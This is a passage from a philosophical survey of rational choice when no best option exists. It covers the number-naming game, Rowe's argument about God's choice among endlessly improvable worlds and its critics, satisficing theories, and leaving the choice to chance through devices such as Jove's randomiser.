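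Arntzenius and colleagues defend the moderate version for cases in which utility has no upper bound. When God offers any finite length of life, they stop asking which choice is rational without qualification and instead rank the choices by how rational they are. Asking for one year is better than asking for none, and asking for two is better still.

The ranking explains what is wrong with asking for one year when a thousand are available. An agent can also use it to decide what to do if God withdraws all but finitely many of the options. But an agent who has all the options can't use it to decide when to stop. It is always sound advice to "double whatever you were going to say", but an agent who always followed that advice would never give an answer. The ranking also doesn't settle whether someone who asks for three years deserves criticism that someone who asks for a trillion does not, since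 each request is better than finitely many of the other whole numbers of years and worse than infinitely many.

Arntzenius and colleagues also ask what would cause an agent to request one lifespan rather than another. They compare the agent to Buridan's ass, which stands between two equally attractive bales of hay and goes to one rather than starve. This shows that an agent can pick without a decisive reason. But the agent has a reason to prefer infinitely many other lifespans to the one it requested, while the ass has no such reason to prefer the other bale.

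In the game of naming a number below 100, it makes sense to say that larger answers come closer to perfect rationality, because the supremum can stand in for the missing best answer. A player who names 99.9 gets 99.9 per cent of the possible gain over naming 0, and this percentage stays the same if we change the unit or the zero point of the utility scale. It seems harsh to call this player irrational when there is so little left to gain.

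The original game has no supremum, so the player can't measure how far an answer falls short of it. Any score that rises towards 1 as the answers get better would be arbitrary. For example, n/(n + 1) gives the answer 99 a score of 99 per cent, while n/(n + 9,801) keeps the answers in the same order but gives 99 a score of 1 per cent. Nothing in the player's preferences favours either score. The player can still measure the gap between two answers, since a billion is better than a million by 999 million units, but one answer is "closer to perfect" than another only in the sense that it ranks higher.

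### Rowe's argument about creation

Philosophers of religion have examined most closely whether it is a fault to pass over a better option. They consider God, who has no trouble naming large numbers and, according to traditional theism, has no faults. Suppose that for every world God could create, there is another that is "slightly, if not vastly" better (Lougheed 2022, *God's Choice of a World*). God then faces the same difficulty as the player of the number-naming game.

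William Rowe argued that no perfect being could be in this position. *Theistic Replies to the A Priori Argument for Atheism* (Kraay 2005) examines the argument as Rowe gave it in his book *Can God Be Free?*. Rowe's principle is that if an omniscient being creates a world when it could have created a better one, there could be a being morally better than it. If there is no best world, this applies to any creator, whichever world it creates. But no being could be morally better than God, as theists traditionally understand God. So if there is no best world, God did not create a world.

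Kraay divides Rowe's principle into two claims. The first is that if the world a creator produces could have been better, then, other things being equal, so could the creator's action. The second is that if the action could have been better, then, other things being equal, so could the creator. *The Number Choosing Game* takes the same two steps, from a larger number to a more rational choice, and from there to a more rational agent.

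*The Problem of No Best World* (Kraay 2010) distinguishes this argument from the problem of evil. The argument doesn't depend on facts about suffering and would apply even if evil were impossible. Its conclusion, that a perfect creator is impossible, is also stronger than that of most arguments from evil.

*God Meets Satan's Apple* (Rubio 2017) summarises another of Rowe's arguments for his position. A creator who cannot create the best world needs a standard for which worlds are good enough. Any standard could have been stricter, and a better creator would have a stricter one, so for any creator, a better one is possible. Rowe also pointed out that many theists accept his principle if there is a best world, since they say God would have to create it, but drop the principle if there isn't one. Kraay does not find this decisive, because many intuitions about finite sets fail for infinite ones.

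Some critics tried to separate the value of God's action from the value of the world. Brian Leftow argued that a world's value depends partly on what free creatures do in it, which God does not control, so the world could have been better even though God's action could not. Kraay replies that what creatures freely do is not part of what God's action produces. Van Inwagen (2024), in *Improvable Creations*, offers another way around Leftow's objection by restating the argument in terms of the lowest degree of goodness that God's decree leaves open. If God could always have guaranteed a higher minimum, the difficulty remains.

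Others replied that a perfect being can't act less than perfectly, so its choice of world must be faultless. Kraay says this begs the question, because the argument is meant to show that there can be no such being. A theist could instead offer independent reasons to think a perfect being is possible and argue that these outweigh the case for Rowe's principle. Kraay also suggests that theists could settle for a God whom nobody actually surpasses, even if a better being is possible. In another article, Kraay (2005) judges that none of three published replies to Rowe is decisive, but Rowe's argument needs more defence than he gave it.

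### Whether there could be a best world

A theist can also answer Rowe by insisting that there is a best world, as Leibniz did. It is then hard to explain why the actual world contains so much suffering, or to say whether God was free to create anything else. *In Defense of No Best World* (Rubio 2019) responds to two recent defences of a best or unsurpassable world.

Kraay proposes a multiverse that contains every universe worth creating and no others. Leaving out any of its universes would remove something good, and adding another would include something not worth creating. Rubio replies that if a multiverse can contain one copy of a universe, it can contain several. A multiverse with 2^κ copies is then better than one with κ copies, because it contains more of them, even when κ is infinite. Kraay denies that exact duplicates can exist side by side, but Rubio says that near-duplicates would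 be enough, such as universes that differ only in some mathematician's favourite number.

The other defence, by Nevin Climenhaga, relies on infinite value. If God never stops creating people and each of them eventually enjoys an infinitely valuable union with God, it seems that no other world could surpass this one. Rubio proposes comparing two worlds item by item and adding up the differences. Suppose both worlds contain God and two apples, and each apple is worth 3 in one world and −2 in the other. God's value is the same in both, so that difference is 0. (Rubio uses surreal numbers, an extension of the ordinary numbers in which subtracting an infinite quantity from itself gives 0.) The apples differ by 10 in total, so the world with the better apples is better, even though both worlds have infinite total value.

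Rubio calls this a defensive project. His replies show that some arguments for a best or unsurpassable world fail, but don't prove that there is no best world.

### Hasker's reply and whether "ought" implies "can"

William Hasker accepts that there may be no best world but denies that this exposes a fault in the creator. He relies on Thomas Morris's claim that failing to do better than one did is a defect only if it is possible to do one's best. If no world is best, God necessarily fails to create the best one, and nobody thinks this is a fault. God also necessarily creates a world when a better one was available. Hasker says this can't be a fault either, because nobody can be at fault for something that nobody could possibly avoid.

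Rowe answers with the case of a creator who chooses the least good of all the worlds it could create. By Hasker's reasoning, this creator is not at fault for failing to do better. Rowe finds it incredible that no being could be better than this one. Kraay notes that the example doesn't show where Hasker's argument goes wrong. Hasker can also accept that the creator is at fault for some other reason, such as choosing a world that is too poor, but he would then need to explain what makes a world too poor.

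Rowe also distinguished the general failing of creating a world that is less than the best from the particular failing of creating one world when a specific better one was available. Kraay doubts that this distinction helps, because if a kind of action isn't wrong, a particular action can't be wrong simply for being of that kind. He prefers the simpler reply that there is no best world for God to fail to create, but whichever world God chose, God could have created a better one.

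Kraay's reply seems right, and it gives some support to Rowe's distinction. A player of the number-naming game has to name a number that is not the largest, but doesn't have to name 7. A player who names 7 can't defend the choice by saying that every number has a larger one, because this doesn't explain why they didn't name 8. Still, the same complaint would apply to a player who named 8 or any other number.

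Hasker's argument resembles the principle that "ought" implies "can", on which people ought to do something only if they can. Since the player can't name the largest number, the principle implies that it isn't true that the player ought to. But the strong version of the view can be stated as a separate prohibition on naming each number, rather than as a requirement to name the largest. The player can obey any one of these prohibitions by naming a different number.

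The player can't obey all of the infinitely many prohibitions. This is an objection only if we also accept a principle usually called agglomeration, which says that an agent with several obligations is obligated to fulfil them all together. Agglomeration causes no trouble here for finitely many obligations, because the player can obey any finite number of the prohibitions at once. If the prohibitions cover every number up to a million, for example, the player can name a million and one.

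So someone can consistently accept that "ought" implies "can", accept agglomeration for finitely many obligations, and still hold that every answer is irrational. An opponent has to argue that agglomeration also holds for infinitely many obligations, which seems hard to settle without first deciding what to say about cases like this one.

### Whether Rowe's principle needs a best option

Critics of Rowe can instead accept that we should criticise someone for declining a better option when there is a best one, but deny that we should do so when there is none. Brown and Nagasawa (2005) make this argument in *The Best of All Possible Worlds*, against the principle that a perfect creator ought not to create any world other than the best.

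Brown and Nagasawa first consider ties. If two worlds are equally good and better than all the rest, neither is better than every other world, but it would be odd to forbid God to create either. Likewise, if giving to either of two famine charities would do the same amount of good, it isn't wrong to give to one of them. We can fix this by counting a world as best if no other world is better. Brown and Nagasawa then consider an endless series of better and better worlds, perhaps because one can always add more happy creatures or make the existing ones happier. The revised principle forbids God to create any of these worlds, which they find highly counterintuitive.

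They support this with a story about a car. You are driving towards a bystander who cannot move, and you can't steer. The car is 50 metres away and will stop in time only if you brake when it is more than 20 metres away. The brakes become more reliable the further the car has travelled, so it is better to brake at 30 metres than at 40, at 21 than at 30, and at 20.5 than at 21. At 20 metres it is too late, so there is no best distance. Brown and Nagasawa think it absurd to say that you ought not to brake at any of these distances, and say that any acceptable solution must allow you to brake at 21 metres.

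A defender of rational dilemmas could reply that not braking is also wrong, and much worse, so the principle does not imply that you should let the car hit the bystander. Even so, it is hard to believe that someone who brakes at 21 metres has acted wrongly. But the chance that the brakes work can't exceed 1, which limits how much better you could have done. If the brakes improve gradually, braking at 21 metres is only slightly worse than braking a little later. Endlessly improving worlds may have no such limit, in which case every world is far worse than some other. The car example therefore supports a lenient verdict more strongly in the game of naming a number below 100 than in the original game.

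Van Inwagen also rejects Rowe's principle and says he can't see why anyone would find it plausible. He accepts that God can't do less good than he is able to, but only if some state of affairs within God's power is unsurpassed. In his example, the Devil tells Susan, a perfect mother, to choose any probability greater than 0, and promises to make that the probability that her son will come to a bad end. Whatever she chooses, she could have chosen a smaller probability. Van Inwagen thinks this is irrelevant to whether she is a perfect mother, because that depends only on what she is like in herself, not on whether her options include a best one.

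Van Inwagen considers the objection that very small probabilities don't matter, so Susan can simply choose one of those. In reply, he changes the story. The Devil has multiplied the probability by some enormous number N, which Susan doesn't know, and offers to divide the result by any number she names. Since she doesn't know N, he says, the larger the number she names, the better. But this doesn't fully answer the objection. The multiplied probability can't be more than 1, so Susan can reduce it to at most one in a trillion by naming a trillion, whatever N is.

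We could remove the limit by having the Devil offer Susan's son as many extra years of happy life as she names. It is still plausible that she can be a perfect mother if she names an enormous number, but few people would agree that she is one if she names 2. Van Inwagen could say that naming 2 shows that she is careless or doesn't love her son enough, which are facts about what she is like in herself. Judging Susan by what her choice reveals about her would let him avoid counting every choice as a fault. But he would have to explain why naming 2 reveals a fault and naming a trillion doesn't.

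### Rubio's paradox of creation

Rubio argues that the problem arises even without a principle as strong as Rowe's. He starts from three norms he considers weak and plausible. In his setting, one option dominates another exactly when it is better.

- An option is impermissible if an impermissible option dominates it.
- If there are at least two options, it is impermissible to choose one that every other option dominates. Rubio calls this norm No Worst.
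- If an option is permissible on some menu, it remains permissible when other options are removed. This is Amartya Sen's condition α. Rubio's illustration is that if LeBron James is one of the best basketball players in the world, he is one of the best in the United States.

He adds a thesis from classical theism that a world is possible only if God could have created it. God is necessarily rational and good, so if it would be irrational or wrong for God to create some world, that world is impossible.

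Suppose that God may not create a certain world, A. By the first norm, God may not create any world worse than A either. All these worlds are therefore impossible, so God does not have the option of creating them. Rubio at first assumes that each world has a next better one. On that assumption, the world just above A is now the worst remaining option. By No Worst, God may not create it, so it is impossible too. The world above it is then the worst, and so on. Rubio concludes that infinitely many such steps rule out every world. But at least one world is possible, since one is actual.

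The same process doesn't apply to an ordinary player of the number-naming game. No Worst forbids naming 0, but the player is still able to name it, so 0 remains an option and 1 doesn't become the worst one. The process continues in God's case only because God is unable to do anything impermissible.

Rubio credits David Black with another version of the argument, which does not require each world to have a next better one. For any world W, there is a smaller menu that contains only W and the worlds better than it. W is the worst option on this menu, so by No Worst, God may not choose it. If W were permissible on the full menu, then by condition α it would also be permissible on the smaller one. So W is impermissible on the full menu. Since W could be any world, God may not create any world.

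Black's version applies to ordinary agents too. If the only options are 7 and the numbers above it, 7 is the worst, so the player may not name it. By condition α, the player also may not name 7 when every number is available. The same argument applies to every other number, so No Worst and condition α together imply that the game is a rational dilemma.

Together, No Worst and condition α forbid every dominated option. Suppose that one option, b, dominates another, a. On a menu containing only a and b, No Worst forbids a. By condition α, a is then impermissible on every menu that includes b. Rubio rejects the rule against dominated options because it leads to disaster in some infinite cases. If we reject the rule for infinite menus, we must also reject either No Worst or condition α, at least in its general form.

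### Rubio's way out

Rubio's solution to the paradox is to deny that there is any world God may not create. He adopts Marilyn McCord Adams's view that God has no obligations to creatures, because they are so small compared with God that they are not part of the same network of rights and duties. On his account, God can still act for reasons, but no norm of morality or rationality limits which world God creates. He thinks giving up the claim that God exists necessarily would not be enough to escape the paradox, because the argument can be restated using partial worlds that leave open whether God exists. He also rejects replacing No Worst with a rule that permits any option that is good enough.

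This view has serious drawbacks, which Rubio accepts. It implies that God could create an arbitrarily bad world and that, if God leaves some outcomes to chance, no gamble is too risky for God to take.

Answering the two versions of the paradox also requires different concessions. The version that eliminates worlds one after another assumes that there is some world God is not permitted to create. If every world is permissible and none is the worst, the elimination never starts, even if No Worst still applies to God. Black's version instead derives from No Worst and condition α that every world is impermissible. Anyone who answers it by saying that every world is permissible must therefore also exempt God from one of these two norms, as Adams's view allows.

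Exempting God doesn't help the player of the number-naming game, because both norms would still apply to that player. It seems better to change the norms for everyone, and condition α is the more natural one to give up. No Worst seems right on a menu of two numbers, since nobody should choose the smaller of two prizes that cost the same. Condition α seems right when "permissible" means "among the best", as in the basketball example, but no number on the full menu is among the best. If any answer is permissible there, it must be permissible for some other reason, and that reason may not hold on a smaller menu that has a best option.

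Brown and Nagasawa criticise choosing a less-than-best option only when there is a best one. On their view, a player who is allowed to name a billion when every number is available may be forbidden to name it when the only other option is a billion and one, because a billion and one is then the best answer.

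## The view that a good enough option is rational

The most popular explanation of how a billion could be a permissible answer is that it is good enough. An agent satisfices when they take an option because it is good enough, whether or not a better one is available. Economists first used the idea for agents who don't know all their options. Some philosophers have extended it to agents who knowingly turn down a better option, as the player of the number-naming game must.

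### Stopping a search

The economist Herbert Simon argued in 1955 that people cannot choose as economic theory said they should, because they would have to identify every possible outcome of an action, determine its value and estimate its probability. Kraay (2013) explains in *Can God Satisfice?* that Simon's agent instead sorts outcomes roughly into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and may choose any satisfactory one.

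Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, treats satisficing as a rule for ending a search. A diner who satisfices walks along a cafeteria counter and takes the first meal that is tasty and nutritious enough. A diner who optimises looks at every meal, or stops when further search isn't worthwhile. The optimiser stops when P × G − C is less than zero, where P is the probability that further search will turn up something better, G is the gain from finding it and C is the cost of searching.

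Suppose someone selling a house has an offer of $150,000. They think that waiting another week has a 30 per cent chance of bringing an offer $10,000 higher, and that the week will cost them $4,000. The expected gain is $3,000, less than the cost, so an optimiser accepts the offer. A satisficer who decided beforehand that $150,000 would be enough also accepts it, but without estimating any probabilities. Schmidtz stresses that the two sellers do the same thing for different reasons and need different information.

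Satisficing in one part of life can also help someone do as well as possible overall. A person who spends months finding the best available house has less time for everything else they care about, so Schmidtz says that someone who optimises over their life as a whole will often settle for a satisfactory house.

These reasons for stopping don't apply to the number-naming game. The player already knows all the options, and thinking of a larger number takes no time or effort. In the formula above, P is 1 and C is 0, so the result is always positive and an optimiser never stops. Simon's theory doesn't justify stopping either, because his agents satisfice only while they are still looking. Slote (1985), in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, quotes Simon's remark that a firm with several satisfactory alternatives "will choose the best of those known to be available". The player knows of infinitely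 many satisfactory numbers, and none is best.

### Turning down a known better option

Slote goes further than Simon and argues that a rational agent may knowingly reject a better option for one that is good enough. You might turn down a free afternoon snack that you know you would enjoy because you are fine as you are. A fairy-tale hero who is granted one wish might ask for just enough money for the family to live comfortably, even though they could ask for more, and might stick to the request when asked if they are sure. Readers don't usually think this hero is irrational.

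The hero's wish resembles the number-naming game, since there is always a larger sum to ask for. Slote explains the wish by saying the hero is moderate. More money would make the hero better off, but it is much more than they need. To show that lack of need is a reason, Slote imagines someone offering us one or two free copies of the same newspaper. Many of us would take only one, even if a second were no trouble to carry. The second copy would leave us neither better nor worse off, so our reason for refusing it has nothing to do with well-being. If lack of need counts in this case, Slote sees no good reason to say it can never outweigh a gain in well-being.

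But a moderate person may still have a best option. Slote separates the value of a choice from the value of its result. The hero would be better off with great wealth than with moderate wealth, but may still think it best to ask for moderate wealth. In the number-naming game, the utilities already rank the answers by the player's own standards, including any preference for moderation. A player who saw no point in having more than a million units would not rank a million and one above a million, and so would be playing a different game.

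Slote's later book *Beyond Optimizing* (1989), which Kraay summarises, describes a fountain of youth that gives people more life and happiness the closer they stand to it. There is no closest possible position, so no position is best. Slote thinks it is rational to stand at some distances, even though standing closer would have been more rational. He compares this to supererogation in ethics, where an act is permissible although a better one was available. On this view, an answer in the number-naming game can be less than ideally rational without being irrational.

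### Whether there is a competing reason

Tucker (2016), in *How to think about satisficing*, distinguishes two ways of knowingly taking less of a good than one could. In "motivated submaximization", an agent wants as much of the good as possible but accepts less because of a competing reason. For example, someone who wants to do the most good overall may still refuse to violate another person's rights. In "radical satisficing", the agent wants a certain amount of the good for its own sake and, without any competing reason, takes an option because it provides that amount.

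Tucker treats cases without a best option as a kind of motivated submaximization. He imagines a genie who will give you any degree of well-being you choose. You want as much as you can get, but because no choice is best, you have a competing reason to accept less. He reports that many philosophers find it obvious that you could rationally choose some very high degree. One of them is Schmidtz, who otherwise finds it hard to see the point of choosing a suboptimal option once the agent has ranked all the options.

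In *Is motivated submaximization good enough for God?* (2021), Kraay examines whether the lack of a best option can be a competing reason. He is discussing God's choice of a world, but his doubts also apply to the genie. One doubt is that it seems irrational to aim for the greatest possible amount if you know there isn't one. We can answer that you prefer more to less, which doesn't require aiming for a maximum.

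Tucker requires a competing reason to be independent of the good in question, and Kraay also doubts that the lack of a largest number meets this requirement. This objection seems decisive. Tucker also says that a reason competes with the case for an option only if it doesn't equally justify choosing that option. But the lack of a largest number justifies naming a billion and one just as much as it justifies naming a billion, so it can't be a reason to prefer the smaller number. A promise never to say a number above a billion would be a competing reason, but if the promise mattered enough to the player, a billion would be the best answer.

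Kraay also objects that the proposal begs the question. Tucker seems to count something as a competing reason only if it succeeds in justifying the choice, so calling the lack of a best option such a reason assumes that the choice is justified. Tucker can appeal to our judgement about the genie instead, but some philosophers reject that judgement and hold that no choice in such cases is permissible.

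If the game's description is complete, a defender of satisficing has to show that the player may accept less even without a competing reason. The player would prefer a larger number to any number they name, and so differs somewhat from Tucker's radical satisficer, who doesn't care about getting as much as possible.

### Absolute and comparative thresholds

An option can be "good enough" by an absolute threshold, which is a fixed level of value, or by a comparative threshold, which depends on what else is available. A comparative threshold might be 90 per cent of the value of the best option. If the options are worth 85 and 1,000, both meet an absolute threshold of 80, but only the second meets the comparative one. If they are worth 70 and 75, neither meets the absolute threshold, but both meet the comparative one. Thomas Hurka made this distinction in *Two Kinds of Satisficing* (1990), and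 Tenenbaum uses it in *Acting and satisficing*. Slote combines the two thresholds when he says that an act may be acceptable if its consequences are very good and also close enough to the best available.

A comparative threshold can work without a best option if utility has a supremum. Let s be the supremum and ε a positive margin chosen in advance. An option is ε-optimal if its utility is at least s − ε. In the game of naming a number below 100, s is 100. If ε is 0.01, any answer of 99.99 or more is ε-optimal. An answer of 99.98 is not, because the player could have named 99.995, which is better by 0.015. Writers on artificial agents apply the same test to policies, which are rules for what to do in every situation.

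If the supremum s is finite, then for every ε > 0 at least one option is ε-optimal. If every option had a utility below s − ε, no utility would exceed s − ε, which is smaller than s. This is impossible, because s is by definition the smallest number that no utility exceeds.

We can also define ε-optimality without the supremum by calling an option ε-optimal if no available option is better by more than ε. This definition also makes sense in the original number-naming game, but no answer satisfies it. Whatever number x the player names, they could have named a whole number greater than x + ε, even if ε is a trillion. Using a percentage margin doesn't help either, since the player could have named a number a hundred times as large as x.

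If we rescale the utilities as before, so that naming n is worth 100 − 100/(n + 1), every answer of 9,999 or more is ε-optimal with a margin of 0.01. The original player's utility has no supremum, so only an absolute threshold can separate the answers that are good enough from the rest.

### Whether the threshold is arbitrary

If the threshold is a million, naming a million is rational and naming 999,999 is irrational, but it is hard to believe that a difference of one could matter so much. A defender can reply that "good enough" is vague. The answer 2 is clearly too low and a trillion may clearly be enough, but there are many borderline cases in between and no exact number at which answers become rational.

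Vagueness explains why the threshold isn't sharp, but not why it lies around a million rather than a quadrillion. Schmidtz observes that people's idea of what is good enough tends to rise with their expectations, and says it is rational to set goals based partly on what one can attain. But the player can attain any finite amount, so a threshold that rose with what was attainable would rise without limit.

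It seems more promising to base the threshold on what makes a life go well. Tucker assumes for his purposes that an option is good enough if the agent flourishes in it. If the prize is extra years of pleasant life, we might say that a few thousand are plenty and one is too few. But if the prize is a number of units of utility, we can't say this without knowing what a unit is worth. An interval scale leaves us free to choose the unit, so a million units could be a wonderful life or a trivial benefit. To apply an absolute threshold, we therefore need more information than the game provides.

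Kraay notes that Bruce Langtry, who defends satisficing in God's choice of a world, says only that a good enough world must not be disappointing and must be far better than worlds that only just avoid being disappointing. This leaves the threshold vague, but Kraay doesn't think a defender in that debate has to say more. That seems right if the question is whether God could permissibly create any world at all, but a player who wants to know whether a million is enough has more reason to object to the vagueness.

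### Taking a loss for nothing

Ben Bradley raised another objection in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006), which argues against the moral view that an act is right if its consequences are good enough. Tucker quotes his complaint that satisficing permits someone to choose a worse act over a better one for no reason at all. Suppose that 80 units of well-being are enough, and you can give a stranger either 90 or 100 by pressing one of two buttons. The view permits you to press the button that gives 90, even though pressing it is no easier for you and benefits nobody else. Philip Pettit made a similar objection to Slote, saying that a moderate person has a reason to choose moderate wealth but no reason to choose it over great wealth.

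Slote replies that Buridan's ass needs no reason to choose one bale over the other, but the two buttons, unlike the bales, aren't equally good. Tucker offers a stronger reply by separating two things a reason can do. It can justify a choice, which makes the choice acceptable unless something counts against it. It can also require a choice, which makes it wrong not to choose that way unless a competing reason excuses this. Critics of satisficing assume that we always have a requiring reason to choose the better of two options.

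Tucker proposes that if an option is not good enough, the fact that another is better both justifies and requires choosing the better one. If the option is good enough, the same fact justifies choosing the better one but doesn't require it. So if 9 million units of well-being is good enough, an agent who can have either that or 9 million and one may choose either. Tucker doesn't claim to have shown that his proposal is true. He says that its opponents have assumed it is false without argument, and calls the result a kind of stalemate.

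Ordinary cases suggest that the proposal permits too much. Tenenbaum imagines a buyer who writes down two offers for the same house, one of $150,000 and one of $160,000. If the offers are otherwise identical, taking the lower one would obviously be irrational for the seller, even if $150,000 is a good price. Slote comes close to conceding this. He says that a moderate seller with firm offers of $80,000 and $90,000 may take the higher one, partly because the seller might someday need the extra money.

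A defender can respond as Brown and Nagasawa do, by limiting the permission to menus without a best option. The seller must then take $160,000 and you must press the second button, but the player may still name a billion. On this view, the lack of a best option removes the requirement to take a better option, but is not itself a reason to name a billion. The threshold is needed only to rule out answers such as 2.

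This limit makes the view more plausible but less general than Tucker's proposal, because being good enough no longer makes an option permissible by itself. The defender also has to explain why adding a best option to the menu restores the requirement. The natural explanation is that the agent can then fully comply, but an opponent can reply that someone who names a billion could also have done better.

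### Dilemmas for satisficers

Roy Sorensen rejects even this limited permission in *Originless Sin: Rational Dilemmas for Satisficers* (2006). Kraay contrasts Sorensen with John Pollock, who imagined a bottle of wine that improves every day. Pollock thinks its owner may rationally drink it on any day when it is good enough. Sorensen says that in this case "reason declares there is no permissible alternative". According to Tucker, Sorensen holds that the lack of a best option guarantees that the agent's choice is irrational.

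According to Kraay, Langtry argues that a correct theory of rational choice should advise people who face an endless series of better and better outcomes to select a good one, so it can't also advise them against each of the good outcomes. This assumes that a correct theory must permit some choice, which Sorensen denies. Langtry's view is more useful to someone who has to choose, but this doesn't show that it is true.

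Satisficers can also face a dilemma if the options approach the threshold without reaching it. Suppose an agent has to name a number below 100, and 100 is the lowest amount that is good enough. Tenenbaum says that a satisficing rule may require agents to take the best option when none is good enough, but there is no best option here. On Tucker's proposal, the agent has a requiring reason to reject each answer in favour of a better one, so without competing reasons, every answer is wrong.

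Lowering the threshold to 99 would solve this problem, but it would arise again on a menu of numbers below 99. A better solution is to permit an option if it either reaches an absolute level or is ε-optimal. This rule permits at least one option on any menu whose options all have finite utilities. If the utilities have a finite supremum, some option is ε-optimal, by the proof given earlier. If they don't, some option exceeds the absolute level, however high it is set.

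The combined rule avoids dilemmas only because we designed it to. Sorensen could say that it permits some irrational choices, and someone who finds all thresholds arbitrary will now object to two of them. Still, the rule shows that satisficing need not produce dilemmas. It also fits our judgements fairly well, since 99.99 seems an acceptable answer when every option is below 100, even if we would ordinarily hope for more.

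### Long-term aims with vague ends

Tenenbaum agrees that a general permission to take whatever is good enough is implausible. He also thinks many apparent examples of satisficing, such as accepting a good price to avoid weeks of anxiety, are really ways of doing as well as possible. But he argues that even a perfectly rational agent with unlimited powers of calculation must sometimes satisfice, because of the kinds of aims people have.

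His example is Mary, who wants to run a marathon but also likes to sing. At any moment, she would rather sing for one more second than train, and one second makes no significant difference to her training. But if she always sings, she will never be ready for the marathon, which she would find unacceptable. Her aim is vague. It doesn't require her to train at any particular moment, and there may be no exact point at which it becomes too late to start.

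Tenenbaum holds that at each moment Mary is permitted to sing, because she prefers it, but is also permitted to train. Over the whole period, however, she must choose to train often enough to be ready for the race. He argues that she can't aim for the most singing compatible with running a marathon, because one more millisecond of singing would never make the difference, or at least she could never know that it would. She succeeds if she sings enough and trains enough.

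This is a good defence of satisficing for people with vague aims, but it doesn't cover the player of the number-naming game, who makes a single choice and ranks the options exactly. Tenenbaum grants that instrumental rationality requires an agent with a complete preference ordering to maximise. The player can't do this because no number is best. Mary's preferences also differ from the player's in that they aren't transitive, as Tenenbaum acknowledges.

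His account applies more naturally to the owner of the improving wine. Most people who keep a good bottle want to enjoy it with friends within the next few years. Waiting one more day never defeats this aim, but waiting forever does, so the owner may open the bottle on any of many evenings. An immortal owner who cared only about how good the wine was when they drank it would not have this aim, and would always have a reason to wait another day.

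## The view that the choice may be left to chance

A player who counts every number above a million as good enough still has infinitely many answers to choose from, and each is worse than some of the others. Some philosophers think the player may leave the choice to chance, either by using a random device or by naming a number for no particular reason.

### Picking and choosing

In "Picking and Choosing" (1977), Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguish two ways of selecting an option. People choose when they select an option because they prefer it to the others. They pick when they are indifferent between the options but would rather have one of them than none. A shopper who wants tomato soup has to pick from a shelf of identical cans, because there is a reason to take a can but no reason to take any particular one.

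By this definition, nobody can pick in the number-naming game. The player would rather name any positive number than say nothing, but is not indifferent between any two numbers.

We could widen the definition of picking to cover any case in which an agent has reason to take some option but no option has the most reason in its favour. The player would then count as picking, but this wouldn't show that picking is rational in such a case. The player has reason to prefer a different option, unlike the shopper and Buridan's ass.

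### Jove's device

In *How an Unsurpassable Being Can Create a Surpassable World*, Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder (1994) defend arbitrary selection among unequal options. They are replying to Rowe's principle that if a creator passes over a better world, someone could be morally better than that creator. In their example, Jove is a good, all-knowing and all-powerful creator who finds that for every world he could create there is a better one. He first sets aside the worlds that fail certain standards, such as worlds in which some people's lives are not worth living. He numbers the remaining worlds from the worst upwards, starting at 1, and builds a device that selects a number at random. The device selects 777, and Jove creates that world.

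They argue that nobody in Jove's position could show themselves morally better than Jove by acting differently. Someone who created nothing would not be better, since a world of happy creatures has more to recommend it than an empty one. Juno uses an exact copy of Jove's device and gets world 999, which is better than his world, but neither controlled the result. One might object that courts punish a drunk driver who kills a child more severely than one who gets home safely. They reply that even if the first driver did an additional wrong, this alone doesn't make him a worse person.

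Thor creates world 888 without a device. He can't be better than Jove simply because 888 is better than 777. If he were, he would also be better than Juno, Jove's moral equal, even though her world is better than his. Perhaps Thor is better because he refuses to settle for a world when he sees a better one, but Jove rejected that rule because anyone who followed it consistently would never create anything. Another creator, Jac, discards some of the worst acceptable worlds before using the device. If he has a reason to do this once, he has the same reason to do it again, so he never uses the device.

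Selecting a device leads to a similar regress. Jove could build many different devices, and if he ought to select one at random, he needs a second device to do so and a third to select the second. Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder suggest that he could end the regress by picking a device arbitrarily. But then he could just as well have picked a world arbitrarily. They accept this, and say that creating world 777 without using a device would not have reflected badly on Jove.

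Grover (2003), in *This world, ‘Adams worlds’, and the best of all possible worlds*, thinks it unfair to use the device to persuade readers and then drop it. We excuse Jove for creating a worse world than Juno because he didn't control what his device would select. If he simply picks a world, nothing outside his control explains the difference. This objection seems right. The remaining argument is that Jove would achieve nothing if he always held out for a better world. That is a good reason to create some world, but it doesn't show that choosing 777 was as defensible as choosing 999. Steinberg (2005), in *Why an unsurpassable being cannot create a surpassable world*, also disputes that Jove is morally unsurpassable, whether or not he creates at random.

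Jove's knowledge causes another difficulty. Grover says that if Jove knows in advance which number each device would select, he can rank the devices by their results, and choosing a device is then no different from choosing a world. If there is nothing to know in advance, Jove risks creating world 1. An ordinary player of the number-naming game can't foresee what a random device will do, and so faces only the risk of a low number.

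Grover also imagines Freya, who is good and wise but not all-powerful. She creates the best world she can, world 1,000, so things would have gone better if she had existed instead of Jove. Similarly, in the number-naming game, a player who can't name any number above 1,000 will name 1,000 and do better than an unlimited player who picks 777. It is odd that a rational player could do worse by having more options, though the same objection applies to a satisficer who stops at 777.

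### Thor's higher standard

Rowe replied that Thor is morally better than Jove because Thor has a higher standard. Jove was prepared to settle for world 777 and Thor was not. Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder (1996), in *The Real Problem of No Best World*, take Rowe to mean that Thor would accept nothing below 888, and they ask whether he has a reason for drawing the line there. If he draws it arbitrarily, he is no different from Jove. If his reason is that the worlds from 888 up are better than those below, the same reasoning would lead him to reject 888 in favour of 889, and so on forever.

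Thor might instead have a principled standard, such as rejecting any world with pointless suffering. If there are only finitely many such standards, we can suppose that Jove already uses the strictest, so Thor can't have a stricter one. The 1996 reply adds that we have no reason to believe there are infinitely many.

Kraay (2006), in *God and the Hypothesis of No Prime Worlds*, reports that Rowe later changed the story so that Thor rejects worlds 1 to 800 and lets a device select from the rest. Rowe also asked why there couldn't be infinitely many standards if there can be infinitely many better worlds. For worlds, the answer depends on what counts as a principled moral standard. In the number-naming game, "name nothing below n" is a different standard for every n, and none is the strictest. If each of these standards is arbitrary, then the one the player uses is arbitrary too.

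Edward Wierenga defends Jove by suggesting that there may be no lowest acceptable world, just as there is no highest. Jove and Thor would then each reject infinitely many worlds and accept infinitely many, so Wierenga denies that Thor has the nobler standard. Kraay objects that if both standards are baseless, we may wonder whether Jove is unsurpassable. Counting rejected worlds also seems the wrong way to compare the standards, because Thor rejects everything that Jove rejects and more. His standard is therefore stricter even if both reject infinitely many worlds.

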